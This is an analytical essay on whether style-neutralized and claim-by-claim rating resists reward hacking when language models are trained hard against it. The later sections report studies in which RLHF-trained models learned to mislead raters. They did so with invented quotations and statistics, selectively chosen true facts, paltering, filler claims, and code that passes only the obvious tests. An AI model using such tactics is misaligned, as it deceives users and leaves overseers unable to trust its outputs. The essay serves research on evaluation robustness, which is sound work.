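# Whether style-neutral and claim-by-claim rating holds up when models are trained hard against it

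## Style-neutral rating, claim-by-claim rating and optimization pressure

Companies train AI language models partly on ratings. People or judge models score a model's answers, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A confident tone, extra length or neat formatting can raise an answer's score without improving its content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested the effect of formatting with pairs of answers that had the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, which adds headings, bold type and bullet lists. Four of the five judge models strongly preferred the markdown version. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the judge models chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

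A presentation-neutralizing protocol is a rating procedure that tries to remove the effect of wording, tone, length and formatting on the score. Style normalization rewrites an answer in a standard style or statistically corrects its score for style. Claim decomposition splits the answer into single statements, and a rater checks and scores each one. Either method can make a one-off judgement fairer, but the effect of training a model hard against such scores is less clear. The model may become more accurate, or it may learn to choose content that wins approval.

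An invented example shows the difficulty. A shopper asks whether a watch is safe to swim with. According to the manual, the watch's 30-metre rating comes from a laboratory pressure test, covers rain and hand-washing, and excludes swimming. The assistant answers:

> Absolutely! With its impressive **30-metre water-resistance rating** and beautifully machined steel case, this watch was born for the pool. In pre-launch trials, 212 of 214 units came through a half-hour swim without a hitch.

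A neutral rewrite might read:

> The watch is suitable for swimming. It has a 30-metre water-resistance rating. Its case is steel. In pre-launch trials, 212 of 214 units worked after a half-hour swim.

The cheerfulness has gone, and the shopper still goes swimming. The list of claims does better:

| Claim | What a checker finds | Effect on the shopper |
|---|---|---|
| The watch is suitable for swimming | The manual contradicts it | A wrong answer |
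| It has a 30-metre rating | The manual supports it | Suggests that swimming is safe |
| The case is steel | The product page supports it | None that bears on the question |
| 212 of 214 units survived a swim | Nothing either way | Looks like proof |

Checking claim by claim catches the false statement at the top, that the watch is suitable for swimming, but passes the 30-metre rating because it is true. A model trained on this score can therefore easily avoid the penalty by leaving out the false statement and leaving readers to infer it from the 30-metre rating.

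### How ratings train a model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. For a prompt $x$, it gives each possible response $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens (words or pieces of words), and a reward function $R(x,y)$ gives the response a numerical score (*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, 2026).

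Ratings can supply the reward in several ways. Annotators can pick the better answer in many thousands of pairs, and developers then fit a reward model, a second network whose scores reproduce those choices. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one answer beats another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. Alternatively, a judge model can grade each answer directly. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had judges grade answers from 0 to 9. They used the average grade as the reward, weighting each grade by the probability the judge gave it, which separates answers more finely than a single integer. A claim-by-claim score can also serve as the reward.

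The simplest way to use a reward is best-of-$n$ selection, which samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the model.

Preference optimization does change it, usually from a fixed set of answer pairs. The common version, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

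where $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the starting model, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a setting that controls drift from that copy. Training raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. The pairs can come from a claim checker as easily as from people. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, built theirs by sampling ten answers per prompt and pairing two that differed most in their share of supported claims. They also required the two to be of similar length, since the more factual answer tends to be the shorter one and DPO would otherwise learn brevity.

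Reinforcement learning scores fresh answers from the current policy at every step. In one widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the policy generates several answers to the same prompt (eight, in the runs by Liu and colleagues), and the update favours those that scored above the group's average. Because new answers are scored throughout training, the policy can find tricks that no fixed set of pairs contains.

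### Rewriting the answer or correcting its score

*Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) gives instructions for a neutral rewrite. They were designed to hide whether a person or an AI had written a sentence of peer review, but the same procedure can be used to produce training rewards. A first pass removes first-person phrasing, abbreviations, formal openers, emphatic adjectives and hedges, and aims for 12 to 25 words. A second states the core observation as a bare fact in 12 to 18 words, so advice to add ablations (tests that remove one part of a system) becomes "Ablation experiments are absent from the paper." Rules like these would delete the exclamation mark from the watch answer and keep the pool trials. They would also delete hedges, which is a drawback because "may survive a short swim" and "survives a short swim" are different claims.

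Rewriting answers into a standard style helps judge models less than one might hope, on the small tests available. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 student solutions that a judge model had badly misgraded and put them into a standard format while preserving their logic. The judge still seriously misgraded 88.9% of them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) studied judge models' tendency to favour their own answers. Rewriting both competing answers into one style cut that bias from 18.7% to 7.2% for one small Llama model. The remaining bias may come from content. Rewriting also introduces artifacts of its own. *RATE* (2024) corrects for these by comparing rewrites with rewrites of rewrites, which noticeably changes its estimates of how length or sentiment affects a reward model.

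Statistical correction leaves the text alone. Chatbot Arena is a public site where users vote between two models' answers, and its leaderboard rests on a Bradley–Terry regression. Arena, as the site is now called, added four style measurements to that regression: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. In simplified form,

$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = (\theta_A - \theta_B) + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k$$

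with $\theta$ for each model's strength, $z_k$ for the difference in style feature $k$ and $\gamma_k$ for its influence on votes. Reading off $\theta$ alone gives a ranking with those features held constant, and the ranking did change, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reported. *WorldPM* (2025) uses the same four features when it tests preference models, adding a weighted style difference to the difference in reward. The correction covers only features that somebody has thought to list. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the list to emoji and the emotional tone of the answer. In Arena's *sentiment control* post the team cautions that the analysis is observational, and that positive tone may simply go along with better answers.

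### Scoring one claim at a time

Most automatic claim checkers follow one sequence, and Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, give a clear version of it.

1. Extract. A language model goes through the answer sentence by sentence and lists the verifiable claims, each describing one event or state. It skips advice, opinion and fiction.
2. Retrieve. Each claim becomes a Google query, and the checker keeps up to ten results.
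3. Label. A verifier, the person or model that decides whether a claim holds, compares the claim with the results. It counts as supported only if every part of it has support.
4. Aggregate. With $T$ claims of which $S$ have support, precision is $P = S/T$ and recall is $R = \min(S/K, 1)$, where $K$ is a typical number of claims for that kind of question. The final score is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$.

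Human annotators labelled 320 claims for Song and colleagues and found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and about 42% inconclusive. Most of the inconclusive claims were labelled that way because the search results neither confirmed nor refuted some part of them. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as "unsupported", so a low score can mean either that an answer is false or that Google's results were not enough to verify it.

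Recall is also suspect because it counts supported claims, up to a quota, whether or not they answer the question. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses VeriScore as its main metric, treats the recall half of the score as a measure of helpfulness.

People can also rate answers from lists of claims. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built a rating screen that shows two answers as lists of claims, fades the claims less relevant to the question and links those that match across the lists. In a study with 160 participants, raters agreed with the reference label 66.3% of the time using this screen and 61.6% using ordinary text, but took 18 seconds longer on average with the screen. The reference labels were other people's preferences about helpfulness, so the gain does not show that raters got better at spotting falsehoods. Shi and colleagues also think the screen is poorly suited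 to holistic judgements of coherence, tone or style.

A rubric applies the same idea to criteria. Someone writes a weighted list of criteria for one prompt, such as "mentions that the rating excludes swimming" for three points, and a verifier checks the answer against each one. The score is the total weight of the criteria met.

### Optimization pressure and the over-optimization curve

Every rating protocol produces a proxy reward, a score used as a substitute for the quality people want. The policy is trained to raise this score. Checking whether quality also improves requires a reference evaluation, a more trusted judgement of the same answers that is not used in training. Optimization pressure is how far training or selection pushes the policy toward high proxy reward.

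Researchers usually track pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy and its starting point,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

KL divergence is zero before training and grows as the trained policy moves away from the starting model. It is the average, over answers the trained policy writes, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under that policy divided by its probability under the starting model. For best-of-$n$ selection, it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 6 for the best of 1,000 answers and about 10 for the best of 60,000.

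The classic measurement comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of readings they needed, so they let a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters play the human. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels and served as proxies. Gao and colleagues then optimized against each proxy and watched the gold score, which climbed at first and later fell while the proxy score went on rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score fitted

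$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning respectively, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Beyond that point, more selection buys worse answers. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores.

In this experiment, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same progress, so KL is a fair gauge of optimization pressure only within one method. If the proxy had differed from the gold score only by well-behaved random noise, the gold score should have kept rising, just more slowly than the proxy predicted. The gold score fell instead, which suggests that the proxy had errors that optimization could exploit. But the gold model was itself trained to predict human preferences, including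 any preference for polish, so the experiment measures the gap between two scorers and does not directly measure accuracy.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same curve under preference optimization. Correcting for length did not eliminate the decline and may have made it worse. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ here is the KL budget. Taken at face value, the formula implies that going from ten thousand comparisons to a million raises the useful KL budget by only about half. Liu and colleagues also saw the rise and fall with judges that grade without reasoning first. None of these runs used neutralized ratings.

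### Persuasion that survives a change of wording

Content-level persuasion wins approval through what an answer says or leaves out, so it survives rewording. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sorts misleading model output into types. Empty rhetoric and vague "weasel words" are largely matters of phrasing, which a rewrite can address, but paltering (misleading with true statements) and unverified claims are part of the content.

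Paltering is misleading someone with true statements. Liang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that praises a fund's strong historical returns and omits its high risks. The watch's 30-metre rating misleads in the same way. Each statement passes its check, and the omission goes unchecked because the list contains only the claims that were made.

Filler claims are true, supported statements that do not address the question. In early training experiments, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It called him an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored high for precision and detail. They also imagine an extreme case in which a model recites the same accurate Wikipedia article in answer to every question. Relevance checks can catch filler, but the common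 metrics lack them. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found that removing irrelevant claims lowered measured precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that answered at length.

Unverifiable specifics are precise, plausible details that the rater cannot check, such as the 212 watches. A strict search-based checker will usually mark them unsupported, but a hurried human or a judge model without search may well treat the precision as a sign of knowledge.

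The watch answer has four claims, two of them supported. With $K = 4$, precision, recall and the final score are all 0.5. If the answer replaced the false claim and the invented trial with two true claims, that the strap is leather and that the warranty lasts two years, all four claims would be supported and the score would be 1. The shopper would still have the 30-metre rating to rely on and no warning against swimming.

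A protocol holds up under training if the reference evaluation keeps improving as the neutralized score rises, at the levels of pressure developers actually use, and if selective truth, filler and unverifiable specifics become no more common than in the starting model. The reference evaluation has to be able to detect these problems, so it should test whether readers come away with the right answer to their question, and it should trace details to their sources more thoroughly than the training-time verifier could.

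If the protocol fails, the neutralized score will keep rising while the reference evaluation stalls or falls. Style left over from an imperfect rewrite could produce the same gap, so evaluators would need to put answers from before and after training into one common style and see whether the gap persists. If it does, the content that the protocol leaves in the rating is the more likely cause. Evaluators could test whether the protocol improves on ordinary ratings by training a second policy on those ratings, using the same method and stopping at the same KL divergence. Nobody seems to have published that full comparison, and most of the available evidence comes from experiments that ran only part of it.

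## What each protocol leaves in the rating, and whether pressure moves there

A good rewriter changes the wording of an answer and keeps its claims. We can write an answer as a pair $(c, s)$, where $c$ is its content and $s$ is its style. If the rewriter turns every answer with content $c$ into the same neutral text $n(c)$, the rater's score is $f(n(c))$. This score doesn't depend on style, so two answers that make the same claims get the same score. The rewrite leaves everything else unchanged, including which true facts the answer mentions and whether the 214 watches were ever tested in a pool, so if the trial impressed the rater before the rewrite, it can still do so afterwards.

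A less faithful rewriter could delete the trial, but it would first have to judge the trial irrelevant or probably made up. That is a judgement about content, and the policy could learn which invented details survive it. Omissions are even harder to fix, because the rewriter has to supply what is missing. To repair the watch answer, it would have to check the manual and add that the 30-metre rating excludes swimming. The rater would then score a warning the assistant never gave, and training would reward the policy for an answer that left it out.

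Claim decomposition has a different gap, since its scores don't reflect how much each claim matters. The simplest claim score is a sum, $\sum_i v(c_i)$, where $v$ is the verifier's mark for a single claim. VeriScore's formula is more elaborate but still only counts claims. Mentioning the leather strap in the watch answer would therefore raise its score as much as mentioning that the watch's water-resistance rating excludes swimming, though the shopper needs only the second fact to know not to swim with it.

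Adding up marks for separate claims goes wrong here because claims inform or mislead in combination. The 30-metre rating misleads on its own but is harmless beside the exclusion, so no fixed mark for it can be right in both cases. Claim-by-claim rating also misses relations between claims. "The maker redesigned the seal in March" and "Returns fell in April" may both be true, and many readers will infer that the new seal worked. That inference doesn't appear in the answer, so it isn't on the list of claims for a verifier to check. An extractor could try to list implied claims too, but that would require guessing what readers will infer.

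A rubric can put a price on an omission, but only on one that its author thought of.

I find no way around this argument for a rewriter that is truly faithful or a score that is truly additive.

However, it shows only that a policy can still raise its rating this way. It doesn't show whether training makes the policy do so more once style is no longer rewarded.

### A toy model of the shift

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Give each answer three traits (accuracy, style and selective content), each measured in standard deviations of the starting model's answers. The starting policy is a standard Gaussian, so every trait averages zero and none goes with any other. Let the reward be

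$$r = x_{\text{acc}} + 2x_{\text{style}} + x_{\text{sel}}$$

For a given KL divergence, the policy with the highest average reward is the same Gaussian shifted in the direction of the weights $(1, 2, 1)$. A shift of length $d$ gives a KL divergence of $d^2/2$. If the KL divergence is limited to $1/2$, the shift is therefore $(1,2,1)/\sqrt{6}$, or 0.41 in accuracy, 0.82 in style and 0.41 in selective content. Neutralization sets the style weight to zero, so under the same limit the shift becomes $(1,0,1)/\sqrt{2}$, which is 0.71 in both accuracy and selective content.

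Many training runs use a penalty in place of a budget. They maximize $\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, and the best policy moves each trait by its own weight divided by $\beta$. Removing style then leaves the other two traits where they were, and the policy stays closer to its starting point. With $\beta = \sqrt{6}$, both versions begin from the same place:

| | Accuracy | Style | Selective content | KL |
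|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style in the reward | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Style removed, same KL budget | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Style removed, same KL penalty | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.17 |

Neutralization either raises accuracy and selective content together or changes neither. Suppose a reader's benefit is accuracy minus $h$ times selective content. Under the budget, neutralization changes this benefit from $0.41(1-h)$ to $0.71(1-h)$. It therefore magnifies the effect of the rest of the reward, which helps the reader if $h$ is below 1 and harms the reader if $h$ is above 1. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as optimizing a proxy that correlates with true reward under a base policy, and ending up with lower true reward than that policy achieved. If the reader's benefit is the true reward, the toy policy falls below its starting point whenever $h$ exceeds 1, with or without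 neutralization.

Best-of-$n$ selection works like a budget, because its KL divergence depends only on $n$. In the toy model, picking the best of four answers moves accuracy and selective content by 0.42 each with style in the reward, and by 0.73 each without it. Reinforcement learning usually has a penalty instead, but a common practice called whitening divides rewards by their standard deviation in each batch. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that this changes the effective KL penalty. Removing style from the toy reward cuts its standard deviation from 2.45 to 1.41. Whitening then scales up what remains, and the two surviving traits end at 0.71 again. Whitening can therefore determine whether the pressure moves to those traits.

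Real traits are also correlated, so changing the reward for one can shift another even under a fixed penalty. Lamparth and colleagues derive that, in a Gaussian model of the same kind, removing a trait with weight $w$ from the reward changes the average of another trait by $-\rho w/\beta$, where $\rho$ is their correlation in the starting policy's answers. If style and selective content have a correlation of 0.3 in the toy model, rewarding style raises selective content to 0.65, and neutralization lowers it to 0.41. With a correlation of −0.3, neutralization raises selective content from 0.16 to 0.41.

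Whether polish and selectivity are positively or negatively correlated in real answers is unknown. Sales pitches tend to be both polished and selective, which suggests a positive correlation and a helpful side effect. But short, plain answers also leave things out, which suggests a negative correlation.

Lamparth and colleagues use "reward bias substitution" for cases where correcting one bias changes another unwanted trait, in either direction, and true quality does not improve. The term alone is therefore not evidence that a new bias has grown. In the example in their main proof, the other unwanted trait falls. The proof also holds if one correlation is reversed, which gives the worrying case where that trait rises.

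### The general case for a shift

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an encyclopedia article on AI alignment, gives the best-known argument that pressure will move. Suppose a search rates $X$ as the best option, and a designer adds a penalty meant to exclude everything inside $X$. The next-best option may be a very similar $X'$ that just avoids the penalty. If a designer forbids a machine that maximizes happiness from administering heroin, the machine will very likely find another drug with much the same effect. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds a reason to expect trouble, which is that the system probably chose the blocked behaviour because it scored high on the original reward.

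The argument applies only when something is searching for whatever scores well, the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the neighbours of $X$, and the designers cannot specify exactly what they value. *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains that tic-tac-toe is too simple, because one can check every square and confirm that no other square works like the centre. Chess is far richer, but its rules define a win exactly, so nobody has to keep patching the definition of a good result. The same is true of a mathematics problem with a checkable answer. Advice to shoppers meets all three conditions.

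Taken literally, though, the argument implies that a policy will move to the *nearest* strategy, which is another kind of polish. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that five contemporary reward models have biases involving length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and that reward models favour or penalize text for resembling the style of particular language models. A statistical correction for length and markdown would not remove that last bias, so a policy might exploit it long before it learned to select which truths to tell. A thorough rewrite removes more of these stylistic options, which makes content the more likely next target.

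The Arbital article recommends permitting known-good categories rather than forbidding known-bad ones. Claim checking partly follows this advice, since a claim earns credit only if it has support. But the checker approves each claim separately, so it doesn't assess the impression the claims give readers together.

Work on Goodhart's law reaches a similar conclusion. The law holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019), following Manheim and Garrabrant, describes four ways this happens. The mildest is regressional Goodhart, where the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes the measure beyond the range where the correlation held. For instance, precise figures may indicate knowledge in ordinary answers, but an answer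 with a figure in every sentence is more likely to be invented.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) defines causal Goodhart as a case where the measure and the goal are linked, but not causally, so changing one may not change the other. In an example from Gao and colleagues, if informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and optimization then produces longer answers that are no better. Specific details could work the same way, because knowledgeable writers include them, but adding them to an answer doesn't make its writer more knowledgeable. Adversarial Goodhart requires a policy that actively manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, and warned that their scaling laws might break down for stronger models.

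None of the four mechanisms requires the exploited feature to be stylistic, so they can still operate on content after neutralization removes the stylistic examples. How much harm follows depends on the errors that remain. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur.

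That result suggests that neutralizing ratings could remove many small errors and leave a few very large ones. A bold heading can probably raise a score only by a limited amount, while an invented clinical trial might raise it a great deal. The fixed-penalty row of the toy model does little to rule this out, because it assumes a linear reward and thin Gaussian tails. KL limits can fail when reward errors have heavy tails, according to work by Kwa and colleagues that *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) summarizes (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback).

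### A training run with a length penalty

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in practice. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against a larger reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. As the penalty rose, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Confidence also predicted correctness less well. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly.

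Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty redirected pressure from length to confidence. The penalty clearly caused the change, since confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the starting model's level in the runs without it. But those runs also show little sign of existing pressure for the penalty to redirect. Unlike a neutral rewrite, which only stops rewarding length, a penalty discourages it. Dropping hedges and explanations is an obvious way to save tokens, so the penalty may simply have created a new pressure towards bluntness.

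The experiment is a good warning about penalizing a single feature. It is weaker evidence about rewriting, because a rewrite that hides length can also hide a confident tone. The runs did not measure selective truth or filler.

Correlations did not reliably predict how training would change a model's answers. Lamparth and colleagues also examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts whose writers had been judged at fault by other users. Answers that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for model and prompt. Training that favours shorter answers might therefore have increased sycophancy, but the trained model showed no significant change. The two studies measured sycophancy differently, which may explain the mismatch.

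### What decides the outcome, and the case for optimism

The result depends heavily on how much weight raters give each trait. If selective content counted three times as much as accuracy in the toy model, the fixed budget would move accuracy by 0.32 and selective content by 0.95 after neutralization. Accuracy would still move slightly more than the 0.27 it moved before neutralization, but most of the effort would go into selective content.

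Removing style may also change how much weight raters give to the features that remain. Polish may distract raters from missing evidence, in which case plain text would make content tricks less effective. Or raters who can no longer go by tone may rely more on numbers and names. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that the relation between length and reward is curved, so a constant weight is a simplification even for length, the easiest trait to measure.

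Exploration also matters, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the policy's samples. Longer answers and bold type appear constantly, but an elaborate arrangement of true facts that leads readers to a false conclusion may be so rare that a group of eight sampled answers seldom contains one. The toy model shows this effect when the spread of selective content is halved. Under the same KL budget, neutralization then raises accuracy from 0.44 to 0.89 but selective content only from 0.11 to 0.22.

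Content tricks may be harder to learn than stylistic ones, because the policy has to predict what a reader will infer from each fact. This is the most promising part of the optimistic case, but it applies more to elaborate deception than to omission. Any short answer leaves something out, so training will have plenty of accidental omissions to reward.

Optimists can also argue that content is easier to audit than style. An auditor can check whether a trial cited in the transcript exists, but the influence of a warm tone is hard to measure. Developers who find such a trick can act on it, and a comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* argues that people who patch chatbots know their systems well enough to write fairly general patches. Omissions are again harder to catch, because an auditor needs the manual to notice that a warning is missing.

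Some of the content that wins approval is also useful, unlike exclamation marks. A shopper may be glad to know that the strap is leather, and a model that adds supported facts to please a rater will sometimes answer the reader's next question. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) allows for this in theory. It includes a benign form of the law and describes earlier work in which the law holds or fails depending on how thick the tail of the goal is relative to the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure. If excellent answers are common enough among the highest scorers, hard optimization can keep improving answers.

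These arguments are plausible but lack direct experimental support. They also fit light training better than heavy training, because accuracy in the toy model can rise without limit, while a real model's accuracy is limited by what it knows. Once the easy gains in accuracy are gone, further increases in the score have to come from something else.

Tools for correcting style may not carry over to that stage. *One Bias After Another* reports that removing particular directions from a reward model's internal activations reduces biases related to length, uncertainty and position, which it classes as "low-complexity". Selective content is probably less simple, because whether leaving out a fact misleads anyone depends on the question, the reader and the other facts in the answer.

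### Why a test on stored answers cannot settle it

Developers often test a correction on a fixed set of answers, for example by checking that the reward no longer follows length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can reliably distinguish a successful correction from substitution or overcorrection, even with access to the true quality of every answer. They keep the test set, the reward and the correction the same, so the test results are identical, and change only the starting policy. Removing the reward for the corrected trait makes the trained policy better if that trait goes with low quality in the starting policy, and worse if it goes with high quality.

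Better agreement with experts on stored answers does not show that neutralized ratings will hold up when a model is trained against them. Evaluators can partly test this if the stored answers came from the starting policy, by reweighting them to estimate what a trained policy would produce. The estimate becomes unreliable when training concentrates on answers that the starting policy rarely gives, which is also when the ratings are most likely to fail.

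Lamparth and colleagues applied a published length correction to five reward models and tested them on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions. With all prompts pooled, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Best-of-$n$ selection, however, compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the four state-of-the-art models ended up favouring shorter answers, three of them with a stronger correlation than before the correction. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of the selected answers fell by 3.6 points for one model.

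Their remedy is to optimize against the corrected reward, using at least two different starting models, and then measure correctness along with traits the correction did not target. They suggest measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and they concede that a clean result rules out substitution only among the traits measured. A test of neutralized ratings would also have to measure selective truth and filler.

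Published work falls well short of this. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on correcting biases in preference-based training. In five, including two that Lamparth's team re-tested, true quality fell in at least one setting. Twelve others reported better quality after optimization but did not track enough other traits to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen did not measure whether optimization improved the policy's answers.

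## Training on plain approval: wrong answers, faulty code and shopping advice

Two experiments trained models on raters' approval, without neutralizing style, and then compared what raters liked with what was true or useful. The models could have won approval through tone and polish alone. If they learned to mislead through content anyway, a style-neutral protocol would still have to deal with the misleading content.

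*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the earlier experiment, in which training reportedly made two small models more convincing to people but hardly better at their tasks. A later review of the experiment's code challenged part of the result, and other researchers have since trained models with persuasion as the stated goal.

### Convincing raters who are short of time

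Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known right answers. QuALITY is a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The researchers reduced each question to two choices, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to pick one and argue for it. APPS is a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

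They trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, and used three rewards. For the reading questions, one reward came from a task-specific model trained to imitate people's verdicts on answers with arguments, and another came from a general model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, the reward was 1 for passing the two easiest APPS tests and 0 otherwise, because raters in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two humans and 0.49 between the full set of tests and human verdicts.

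People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which model had produced them. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
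|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so it compares how convincing their mistakes were.

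The changes in approval rate and error rate show roughly where the extra approval went. Approving one more wrong output raises both rates, while approving one more right output raises approval and lowers error. If correctness stayed constant, the extra approval of wrong outputs is therefore half the sum of the two changes. For programs, that is 14.35 points, so nearly all the extra approval went to programs that did not work. With the task-specific reading reward, approval of wrong answers rose by about 10.8 points, as a share of all answers, and approval of right answers fell by about 4.8.

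The raters' extra errors don't seem to come from carelessness. Raters used their full three minutes on answers from both versions of the model, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of raters made more errors on the trained model's outputs, depending on the reward used in training.

### What the models learned, and which protocol would catch it

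Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more convincing. On a question about redirecting funds to open-access journals, it defended the wrong answer with a made-up quotation that named two researchers and included a figure of $16 billion a year in benefits to the US economy. The rater agreed, citing the statistics. The trained model was also good at choosing real quotations to support wrong answers. On a question about a story, it wrongly argued that beings called Belphins were an alien race, and the rater thought its quotations supplied the necessary evidence.

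The starting model's arguments sometimes switched from supporting one answer to supporting the other, which raters noticed. The trained model's arguments supported one answer throughout, and their logical errors were harder to see. One of them was that hybrid journals use "green" open access because they let authors pay to make an article open. This doesn't follow, but the rater found the logic reasonable.

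The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a rater wrote, while the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first. The trained model's code was more tangled, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. It also had fewer of the slips that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one pair, the starting model's program passed 58.1% of the APPS tests and the trained model's passed only 32.6%. The starting model's program was laid out clearly enough for a rater to see that it had missed a condition. Raters could not follow the trained model's program, but accepted it after it passed the three tests they tried.

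Nobody has run a neutralizing protocol on these outputs, so the following table is a judgement based on the published examples.

| Learned strategy | Neutral rewrite | Claim checking |
|---|---|---|
| Invented quotations and statistics | Keeps them | Catches them if the checker has the passage |
| Real quotations chosen to support a wrong answer | Keeps them | Passes the quotations, may catch the answer |
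| Arguing consistently for a wrong answer | Keeps the argument | Gives no credit for consistency, may catch the answer |
| A plausible but faulty inference | Keeps it | Passes true premises, may catch a false conclusion |
| Code that passes only the obvious tests | Keeps the fault | Catches it only with tests on the inputs that fail |
| Tangled code | Could remove much of it | Doesn't need readable code |
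| Fewer obvious slips in faulty code | Keeps the remaining faults | Catches them only with suitable tests |

A neutral rewrite clearly helps only with tangled code. Even there, the rewriter would have to untangle the program without fixing its bugs, or the rater would approve a program the policy had not written. Rewriting could also make the starting model's errors harder to spot if it turned a self-contradictory argument into a tidy one.

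Claim checking would do much better than plain approval on the reading task. A simple search of the passage would expose the invented quotation. Wrong answers are harder to deter, although the chosen answer is a claim that a checker can compare with the story. An argument with nine genuine quotations and one false conclusion has a precision of 0.9, and a policy could raise that score by adding genuine quotations without changing its answer. To prevent this, a protocol would have to give the conclusion much more weight than the evidence.

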